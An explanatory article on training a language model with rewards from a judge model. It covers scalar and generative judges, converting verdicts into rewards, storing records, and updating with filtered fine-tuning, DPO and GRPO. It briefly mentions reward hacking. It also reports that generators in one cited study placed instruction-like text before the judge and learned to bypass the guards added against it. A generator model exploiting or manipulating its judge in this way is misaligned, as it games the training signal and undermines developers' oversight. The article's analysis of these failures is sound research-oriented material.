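# Training a generator on a judge's rewards: the reinforcement learning loop between generator, judge and reward

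## What the generator, the judge and the reward each do

Reinforcement learning from a judge's rewards trains a language model on scores that a model rather than a person gives to its outputs. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make finished texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs instead of copying finished texts. Each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers apply this method after the initial training on large text collections. It suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a clear explanation or a good story.

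The *generator* is the model that writes the outputs, called the policy in the reinforcement learning literature. The *judge* is the model that reads an input and one or more outputs and gives a verdict. The *reward* is the number derived from that verdict. One network can serve as both generator and judge under different prompts, but each role still needs its own training data.

### One request through the loop

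*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark." The other is a sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. In a training loop, the generator would produce both answers. It can answer the same request in many ways because it samples each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

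In a short comparison, the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained wrote that the longer answer had more detail but named three species when the request was for two, and it chose "Dolphin and shark." The same underlying model without that training praised the longer answer as more comprehensive. Rewarding that kind of comprehensiveness would teach a generator to pad its lists.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns the judge's verdicts on pairs of answers into numerical rewards by counting wins. Suppose the generator writes four answers and the judge compares every pair, which takes six comparisons. If the verdicts are consistent, the answers win three, two, one and no comparisons, and those counts are the rewards. The average reward is 1.5, so the best answer is 1.5 above average and the worst is 1.5 below. For each answer, the training program then calculates which small change to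 each of the generator's weights would make that answer more probable. It moves the weights in that direction for answers above the average and in the opposite direction for answers below it, with larger moves for larger gaps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses group comparisons of this sort, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a better and a worse output without numerical rewards.

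A *reward record* consists of an input, an output and the output's reward. Real runs process many requests at each step. For example, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained its generator for 90 steps with a batch size of 512 and eight outputs per prompt.

### Where the number comes from

The older kind of judge is the *scalar reward model*, which returns a number and nothing else. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single score. They train it on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the better one. The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that output 1 beats output 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

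$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 corresponds to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

A *generative reward model* keeps a language model's ability to write text. It may produce only a verdict, such as the letter A or B, or reason in writing first. A program then extracts the reward from the text or from the probability the model assigned to the verdict. The model can also judge by a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates pointwise judging, which scores one output alone, from pairwise judging, which picks the better of two. Pointwise scores can go directly into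 a reward record, but pairwise verdicts must first be converted, for example by counting wins.

Published results conflict on whether generative or scalar judges are better. According to Lambert, generative judges tend to trail scalar ones on benchmarks for reward models. But Wang and colleagues trained one of each from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same preference data, and the generative judge was clearly better at ranking outputs. Their comparison is better controlled, though it covers only one small model. Most of the generative judge's advantage disappeared when they used the probability of the verdict token as the reward for training a generator. Once a judge's reasoning has settled on "A", the judge tends to give that letter nearly all the probability, so a narrow win and a large one receive almost the same reward.

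Some tasks don't need a judge because a rule or a test can supply the reward. This is called a *verifiable reward*. For example, a rule can check whether the final answer to a sum matches the known answer, and tests can check whether a program works. Such checks take little compute and don't depend on taste. Liu and colleagues point out that they require a known answer or a formal specification, and that they usually give feedback only on the final result. A long solution with one mistake in the middle may therefore get zero reward, the same as nonsense.

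### What the training maximises

Rewards alone would make a poor target, because every judge makes mistakes and a generator can learn to exploit them, a failure known as reward hacking. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from a starting model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

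Here $x$ is an input from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an output, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the first term is the *expected reward*, the average reward over many inputs and the outputs the generator currently tends to write.

That average requires *on-policy data*, meaning outputs sampled from the current version of the generator. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, distinguish it from off-policy data, which a different generator wrote, and from offline data, which come from a fixed dataset. Every update changes what the generator writes, so records from a much earlier version may contain mistakes that the generator no longer makes and omit new ones.

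The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the generator made before reinforcement learning began. To estimate the divergence, the program samples outputs from the generator and averages the logarithm of each output's current probability divided by its original probability. An output that has become twice as probable contributes about 0.69, and an unchanged one contributes nothing. The penalty is largest when the generator often writes text that the starting model would almost never write. This discourages the repeated phrases, stray characters and sudden changes of language that Lambert lists as symptoms of excessive optimisation.

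The coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. Its effect is easiest to see in the generator that would maximise the objective exactly, for which Lambert derives a formula:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If two outputs start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward ends up about 2.7 times as probable as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as probable when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ amplifies a judge's error as much as a real difference in quality of the same size. The starting probability also remains a factor in the formula, so training mostly redistributes probability among outputs the starting model could already have produced.

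The simplest version of the loop needs a generator, a judge and the frozen copy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm common in earlier work, adds a network that predicts future reward, and the actual reward is compared with that prediction.

### What the scored data can train

The most direct use of a reward record is to update the generator that wrote the output. The same records can also train a *further generator*. Developers may keep only the high-scoring outputs and train another model to imitate them as ordinary text. According to Lambert, DeepSeek did this for its R1 model by filtering the outputs of a version already trained with rewards, assembling about 800,000 examples and fine-tuning a model on them. A further generator can also learn directly from improved generators. For example, DeepSeek (2026) trained specialist models with rewards and then merged their skills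 into a single model, DeepSeek-V4.

A third use is to train the judge, and here the generator's records do not serve as they stand. The reward in them came from the judge. If the judge trained on that number, it would learn to repeat the verdicts it already gives, errors included. The judge needs records of its own, in which its verdict is the output and something else supplies the reward. For the ocean request the two kinds of record look like this:

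| | Record for the generator | Record for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The request for two ocean species | The request and both answers |
| Output | "Dolphin and shark." | Written reasoning and a verdict for the first answer |
| Source of the reward | The judge | A label from outside, such as a person's choice |
| High reward means | The judge rated the answer highly | The verdict matched the label |

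The generator's outputs can still enter the judge's records, as part of the input. What has to come from elsewhere is the reward.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, keep these sources separate in an experiment on creative writing. They began with 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a large *reference judge* on these pairs, kept it out of the generator's training, and used it to measure whether rising rewards meant better stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. The reference judge then relabelled about 21,800 more pairs, and those labels were used to train smaller judges. A small judge that reasoned in writing received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 when it did not. After this training, the small judges compared new stories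 from a generator, and their verdicts were used to train the generator. The small judges learned to reproduce the reference judge's verdicts, so they could not correct its disagreements with the original voters.

The outside signal can include more than a choice between two outputs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a third model, gpt-5-mini, to score how similar a judge's written critique is to a person's. This checks the judge's reasons as well as its verdict, but it requires trusting one more model.

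### How learned rewards developed

People were the first judges in this loop. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between pairs of recordings of the agents' behaviour, with a reward model that learned to predict those choices while the agents trained. Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe. OpenAI collected human comparisons, trained a scalar reward model on them, then held that model fixed while PPO trained the generator against it, with a KL penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. By Lambert's figures, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

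In 2022 Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced many human comparisons with the choices of a language model, which read two outputs and picked the one that better fitted a written principle. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more and that of a model's at under a cent. He also says that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas a model's labels are consistent and all carry the same bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a shared bias.

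Those systems usually still used a model's choices to train a scalar reward model. The next change was to train the text-writing judge for the task and have it supply the rewards directly. Mahan and colleagues measured what the training added for an 8-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model picked the preferred answer in their test data 52% of the time when it gave only a verdict, close to chance, and 68% when it reasoned first. After training it reached about 74%, level with a scalar reward model, and it did better than that model on unfamiliar kinds of request. Later systems trained the judge by reinforcement learning. *ConsistRM* (2026) cites DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own evaluation criteria before scoring, and Reward Reasoning Models, which learn to reason before a verdict without examples of good reasoning to copy. Most of these judges still depend on outside labels. *ConsistRM*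 tries to reduce that dependence by deriving the training signal from the consistency of the judge's own outputs.

Lambert argues that developers seldom need to train a special judge unless the task involves private information, because the leading language models already receive extensive training for judging. The gains that Mahan and colleagues found do not refute him, since they came from a small model, but they show that a small judge should be trained before it is used in the loop.

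## Turning the judge's verdicts into a dataset of inputs, outputs and rewards

To build the dataset, developers repeatedly choose an input, sample several outputs from the generator and send them to the judge in a fixed prompt. A program then extracts the verdict from the judge's text, converts it to a number and stores the record. Developers usually do this during the training run, so that each update uses new records. Small choices, such as how to treat a tie or a verdict the program can't read, change what the generator learns.

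### Inputs and outputs

An input is useful only if the generator's outputs earn different rewards, because GRPO learns by comparing outputs to the same input. The generator therefore learns nothing from a question it always answers perfectly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed such questions before training a model to answer questions about images. They sampled eight answers to each question from the starting model and kept only the questions where at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. This cut one collection from 38,870 questions to 9,551 and lowered the starting model's average reward from 0.82 to 0.42. The rule still keeps questions on which every answer fails, and these are equally uninformative until the generator improves.

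The inputs should also differ from those in the judge's training data, where its verdicts may be unusually accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the judges' and generators' training inputs from one public collection, but trained the generators on about 117,000 instructions that the judges had not seen. They held back 1,000 more for testing.

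For each input, the program samples a group of outputs, commonly eight, from the current generator. The sampling needs some randomness so that the outputs differ and can be compared. It also needs a length limit. Yu and colleagues gave a reward of zero to any output over the limit, regardless of its content.

### What the judge sees

Raychev and colleagues used a typical prompt to compare stories. They told the judge that two models had received the same instruction, marked where the instruction and each reply began and ended, and asked for one of two fixed answers, A or B. The fixed answers make the verdict easy to extract. The markers help the judge tell its own instructions from the text it is judging, which may contain sentences that look like instructions. After seeing such outputs in early runs, Liu, Yu and colleagues added a rule and extra formatting to guard against them, but their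 generators later learned to bypass both.

If a judge's prompt contains the correct answer, the judge may give credit for that answer to an output that never states it. Yu and colleagues tested this with deliberately faulty answers. For criteria with a checkable value, their judge only copies the value out of the answer, and a program compares it with the target value. Among answers that lacked a final choice, the system wrongly gave credit on 11.5% when the target values were hidden from the judge and 15.7% when they were included in its prompt.

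When the judge works from a rubric, it should score every output in a group on the same criteria. Otherwise, part of the difference between two scores comes from the criteria rather than the outputs. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared having a judge write new criteria for each output with having the same judge write them once from the request alone. The shared criteria scored 90.6 against 90.3 on a benchmark with two outputs per request, and 83.0 against 81.5 on one with six. The benefit therefore seems to grow with group size, which matters for GRPO.

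### From scores to rewards

An integer score is the simplest verdict to convert. The judge writes it in a fixed place specified by the prompt, and the program reads it from there and uses it as the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 9. Hu and colleagues used 0 to 10 and allowed half points, because with steps of 0.1 the judge often gave scores that its own analysis didn't support. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best range changed with the judge and the dataset.

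Integer scores often tie. The *expected score* breaks many of these ties by using the probabilities behind the score:

$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x)$$

Here $x$ is a possible score and $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigned to it, rescaled so that the probabilities of all valid scores add up to 1. Suppose the judge assigns 0.6 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5. The expected score is 4.2 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 7.1. A second output with 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 5 has an expected score of 6.2. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so keeping only that integer would lose the difference. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), this loss is a main reason a judge's scores contradict its pairwise choices. *JudgeMoE* reports that scores computed from the full distribution usually beat the single score the judge writes.

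The advantage shrinks when the judge reasons before scoring. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that written reasoning concentrates the probability on one score, which brings the expected score close to the most likely one. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with verdict letters. A developer can recover some of the spread by sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the scores, since separate attempts may reach different conclusions.

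For a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an answer is correct, the reward can be the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{Q_{\text{yes}}}{Q_{\text{yes}} + Q_{\text{no}}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{yes}}$ is the total probability of all tokens that count as "yes" at the position where the verdict belongs, and $Q_{\text{no}}$ is the total for "no". If "Yes" has probability 0.5, "yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.2, the reward is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the verdict were sampled instead, the reward would be either 1 or 0, and many outputs would tie. The method requires token probabilities, and some commercial services return them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

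A judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the token probabilities of its verdict. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident when it wrote probabilities as text. Even after they trained it on human judgements, the token probabilities of its verdict matched its accuracy better than the numbers it wrote. They used the token probabilities directly as rewards. Debaters trained on the logarithm of the probability won 41% of debates against those trained on the probability itself, and debaters trained on the log-odds won 42%.

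### Rubrics

With a rubric, the judge decides on each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share that the output meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weight $w_k$ is the importance of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. The problem is to find when $n^3 + 3n^2 + 2n + 1$ is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd and 2024 is even. Five criteria carry weights of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3, a total of 22. One answer met all of them except the second, which was to notice the odd–even conflict, and received 17/22 = 0.77. Another invented a derivation, guessed 337, and met only the requirement to give a final answer, so it received 5/22 = 0.23. A judge that gave each answer one overall score put them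 much closer together, at 0.70 and 0.55. Hong, Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

In a weighted sum, minor merits can compensate for a serious failure. Yu and colleagues prevent this by marking some criteria as essential. Their judge gives each criterion a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program rescales these credits within the group. The reward becomes zero if any essential criterion ends up below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. But if noticing the odd–even conflict were essential in the divisibility problem, both answers would get zero, and the generator would learn nothing from one being much better than the other. Essential criteria therefore work best when the generator already meets them some of the time.

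Scores on one criterion can also bunch together. For example, when the judge measures how closely a transcription matches the original, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten may both score above 0.9. Yu and colleagues stretch such scores within the group. If all of them lie above a passing threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1, so 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.78 and 1. Keeping the scores at 0.5 or above prevents a pass from becoming a failure, but the stretching enlarges the judge's random errors along with the real differences.

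### Win rates

Pairwise verdicts become rewards through the *win rate*, an output's average result against the rest of its group:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

Here $G$ is the number of outputs, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if output $i$ beats output $j$, 0 if it loses and 0.5 if they tie. Take four outputs to one input, which a pointwise judge scores 8, 6, 6 and 4. Suppose a pairwise judge agrees with that order and can't separate the middle two:

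| Output | Pointwise score | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each comparison adds exactly one point to the group's total, so the group's average win rate is always 0.5, however good or bad the outputs are. (Liu, Yu and colleagues give the average as zero, which is true only after subtracting the mean.) The average reward therefore can't show whether the generator is improving. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured progress on a separate benchmark for this reason, while Liu, Yu and colleagues compared their generator's outputs with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

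Win rates also don't show how far apart outputs are in quality. If output 1 had scored 10 instead of 8, its win rate would still be 1. When the verdicts are consistent and there are no ties, the win counts are evenly spaced whether the outputs are nearly identical or far apart. Wang and colleagues argue that rewards should reflect the size of quality gaps and that counting wins achieves this, but it doesn't in this case. A developer can keep some of this information by judging each pair several times and recording the share of votes each output wins. An output that wins five votes out of eight would then earn 0.625 of a win.

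Spacing rewards evenly can help when pointwise scores cluster. *RankBuffer* (2026) ranks the outputs and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to 1. It averaged 3.8 points more across four benchmarks than the best pointwise method it tested. However, the same model supplied the rewards and graded the benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to that model's preferences. Also, if eight outputs are equally good, forced ranking still spreads their rewards from −1 to 1, based on random differences between them.

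### Repeated, reversed and unreadable verdicts

A judge that reasons in writing may reach different verdicts on the same output, and averaging them reduces this noise. Hu and colleagues' judge scored an average of 77.4 across five benchmarks with one verdict per output, 79.2 with two and 80.2 with four. Raychev and colleagues found only modest gains from taking the majority of 5 or 16 verdicts, and used a single verdict during training to save computation. Repeating the judgment does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

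Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which output 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Each output then has one win, so counting wins leaves them tied. Wang and colleagues resolve cycles with repeated votes on each pair. They accept results in order, starting with the most lopsided, and reject any that would complete a cycle. If output 1 beat 2 by 8–0, 2 beat 3 by 7–1, and 3 beat 1 by 5–3, they would reject the 5–3 result and rank output 1 first.

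Judges may also favour a reply because of its position in the prompt. The usual safeguard is to judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Raychev and colleagues counted a verdict for one story as +1 and a verdict for the other as −1, added the two results and dropped every pair whose sum was zero. A judge that always chose the first story would therefore contribute nothing. However, their program also counted an unreadable verdict as zero, which produced an unintended case:

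| Story 1 shown first | Story 2 shown first | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 (+1) | Story 1 (+1) | 2 | Kept |
| Story 1 (+1) | Story 2 (−1) | 0 | Dropped |
| Story 1 (+1) | Unreadable (0) | 1 | Kept |
| Unreadable (0) | Unreadable (0) | 0 | Dropped |

In the third row, a single verdict decides the pair, and it may reflect only the story's position. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges produced malformed text 5–10% of the time before reinforcement learning and less than 1% afterwards. If failures are independent, a rate of 5% per verdict leaves 9.5% of pairs in this state, with exactly one readable verdict, and a rate of 10% leaves 18%. If "no verdict" is a separate value, the program can detect these pairs and either ask the judge again or drop them. *WATERFALL* (2026), a system that compares recordings of trained agents, has such a value for comparisons without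 a valid winner.

A verdict that the program can parse may still be wrong. Before training, Yu and colleagues' judge produced correctly structured output 98.6% of the time but chose the right checking procedure only 82.0% of the time. Developers should therefore check a sample of verdicts by hand as well as count parsing failures.

Dropping pairs also changes the dataset. Only pairs with consistent verdicts remain, so close contests will probably be underrepresented. With win rates, the program doesn't have to drop any pairs, because it can count two opposite verdicts as a tie worth half a win to each output. Outputs 2 and 3 in the example could have tied this way. Judging each pair once in random order, as Arnesen and colleagues did with their debaters, halves the number of judgements. Position bias then favours neither output on average, though it still makes some individual verdicts wrong.

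### What pairwise judging costs

Judging eight outputs pointwise takes 8 verdicts. Comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the number grows roughly with the square of the group size. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. Even their pointwise reasoning judges occupied as many processors as the training itself.

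Tournaments reduce the number of comparisons. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses single elimination, in which each loser drops out, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. For eight outputs, a knockout takes seven comparisons, but it ranks them coarsely: with one point per win, the points are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Half the group ties at zero, including any good output that met the eventual winner in the first round. Yang and colleagues therefore reshuffle the outputs and repeat the tournament. They trained a model to write research reports and measured each method after one pass through the data:

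| Method | Judge calls per input | Training time | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 |

The number of calls is a poor guide to time. One tournament used fewer calls than pointwise scoring but took five times as long, probably because each round can't start until the previous one finishes and each prompt contains two long reports. The drop at four tournaments is hard to interpret because each figure comes from a single training run.

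Comparing outputs with a few fixed reference answers instead of with each other can also save calls. Wang and colleagues count how many of these references each output beats. With four references, 16 outputs need 64 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, but 8 outputs need 32 instead of 28. Because the references don't improve along with the generator, a rising average reward can also indicate progress.

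*RankBuffer* reduces judge computation further by reusing answers the judge has already ranked. For each input, it stores several of these answers, initially four, in order from worst to best. The judge reads them with one new output and returns the output's position in that order. A second call ranks only the outputs given the same position. This took about nine calls per group of eight outputs and used less than half as many judge tokens as Wang and colleagues' win counting, while scoring nearly as well. When the judge saw only labels for the stored answers instead of their text, the score on one benchmark fell from 82.8 to 51.9.

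### What to store

A single update needs little more than the input, the output and the reward. Later uses need more, and storing extra fields costs far less than running the judge again:

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the input, output and group | Comparing two judges on the same output, and outputs within a group |
| Generator version and sampling settings | Separating current records from outdated ones, and repeating the run |
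| Probability of each output token when sampled | Measuring how far the generator has moved since it wrote the output |
| Judge version, full prompt and order of outputs | Rescoring after a change of judge, and measuring position bias |
| Raw verdict, including any reasoning | Correcting parsing errors, finding the judge's mistakes and training the judge |
| Score probabilities or individual votes | Trying another conversion without new judge calls |
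| Whether the verdict was readable | Telling a tie from a failure |

GRPO divides the current generator's probability for each token by the stored probability from when the token was sampled. If a token had a probability of 0.20 at sampling and has 0.25 now, the ratio is 1.25. Without the stored value, the developer would have to keep the generator's old weights and run them again. The score probabilities can also be reused. *JudgeMoE* works entirely from stored score probabilities, combining the distributions of several judges with weights that depend on the example.

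Raychev and colleagues stored their comparisons without unique identifiers for prompts and outputs. As a result, they couldn't reliably measure how often a judge in training agreed with the reference judge on the same outputs, and they couldn't calculate margins of error that allowed for several comparisons sharing one prompt. They also lost the settings of some runs. Their original description gives an output limit of 2,048 tokens, while the surviving script has 1,500.

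## Updating the generator, or a further generator, from the scored data

Once the records have rewards, a training program turns them into changes to the generator's weights. Most update rules share one basic step, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his book, writes in roughly this form:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Moving the weights $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes output $y$ more probable. The update multiplies this gradient by $\Psi$, a number that depends on the output's reward. A positive $\Psi$ makes the output more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero leaves it out of the update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, compares training methods by where their outputs come from and what number multiplies the gradient.

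Three rules are in common use. Applied to the four outputs that the judge scored 8, 6, 6 and 4, they give these results:

| Output | Score | Filtered fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Imitated | Preferred output of the pair | +1.41 |
| 2 | 6 | Unused | Unused | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | Unused | Unused | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | Unused | Rejected output of the pair | −1.41 |

### Fine-tuning on the best outputs

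Filtered fine-tuning also goes by the names rejection sampling and RAFT. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe it in three steps. The program samples several outputs for each input, keeps only those with the highest reward, and adjusts the weights to make the kept set $\mathcal{D}$ more probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

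In the example, $\Psi$ is 1 for the first output and 0 for the rest, so the update treats the fourth output the same as the middle two, even though it was worse. A group's top output also counts as much with a score of 8 as with a score of 3. To keep the generator from imitating the best of a bad group, a developer needs to set a minimum score as well. Xiong and colleagues didn't have this problem, because their rewards marked mathematical answers as right or wrong and they kept only the right ones.

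Xiong and colleagues repeated the three steps with the current generator in each round, using 1,024 problems and four answers to each. Filtered fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6 to 52.3, while GRPO reached 56.3. With GRPO's correction for stale data, explained below, filtered fine-tuning reached 56.1 and improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds. GRPO then overtook it, which they attribute to a fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the generator spreads its probability over possible outputs. Training only on successes concentrates probability on answers the generator already finds, so later rounds contain fewer new ones.

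Filtered fine-tuning is the easiest of the three rules to set up, since it needs only ordinary fine-tuning software. It works better when the outputs are sampled from the current model during training. *DeepSeekMath* compared this with filtering outputs sampled once from the starting model. The results were similar at first, while the two models were still nearly the same, but sampling from the current model gave clearly better results later.

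### Pairing the best output with the worst

Direct preference optimization also learns from bad outputs. For each input, the program takes the highest-scoring output as the preferred one, $y^+$, and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, $y^-$. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired outputs this way for general requests, but for mathematics they drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random.

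Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the rule from the objective with the KL penalty. They took the formula for the generator that maximises this objective and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible output, but it is the same for both outputs to one input. Under the Bradley–Terry model only the gap between two rewards matters, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Every generator therefore implies a reward for each output: $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the output has become since the start. DPO adjusts the weights until these implied rewards fit the judge's verdicts, by minimising this loss:

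$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each step makes the preferred output more probable and the rejected one less probable. The step is weighted by the probability of the wrong order under the implied rewards, which is 0.5 at the start, when both rewards are zero. Suppose training raises the preferred output's log probability by 10 and lowers the rejected output's by 10, a change of only 0.05 per token in a 200-token answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied rewards are then 2 apart and the weight drops to 0.12. With $\beta = 0.01$, they are 0.2 apart and the weight is still 0.45. A small $\beta$ therefore lets each pair keep moving the generator for longer. Rafailov and colleagues found that without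 this weighting the generator could degenerate.

In the example, DPO pairs output 1 with output 4 and discards outputs 2 and 3. It also discards the size of the gap between the paired scores, since 8 and 4 produce the same pair as 6.1 and 6.0. DPO therefore suits a pairwise judge, whose verdicts don't measure the gap anyway. Two outputs per input are enough, so each input needs only one or two verdicts.

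DPO began as a method for fixed datasets of pairs. *Online DPO* draws new pairs from the current generator, has the judge order them, updates the generator and repeats. Raychev and colleagues did this with 192 prompts at a time, two stories per prompt, and 64 pairs per update. Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much the freshness matters. They kept one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model for writing outputs and another for training, and varied how many updates passed before the newest weights went into the writing copy:

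| Method | Updates between copies | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | Never copied | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test answers to general requests, here with GPT-4o as the judge. Training on fixed pairs gave clearly worse results on all three benchmarks. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval and lower on Arena-Hard, so the results give little reason to prefer either for quality alone. With DPO, the answers used for training could come from a copy of the generator up to 100 updates old and still be good enough for mathematics. For AlpacaEval, the copy could be up to 10 updates old.

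### Comparing a whole group

GRPO uses the reward of every output in the group. It first computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The scores 8, 6, 6 and 4 have a mean of 6, so the deviations are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(4+0+0+4)/4} = 1.41$, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Software that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root gives ±1.22.)

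The win rates of the same outputs were 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.354, and the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Standardising removes the level and scale of the rewards and keeps only their relative spacing, which is the same in both cases. When the spacing differs, so do the advantages. If output 1 had scored 10, the pointwise advantages would be +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15, and training would make the middle two outputs slightly less likely, while the advantages from win rates would stay the same.

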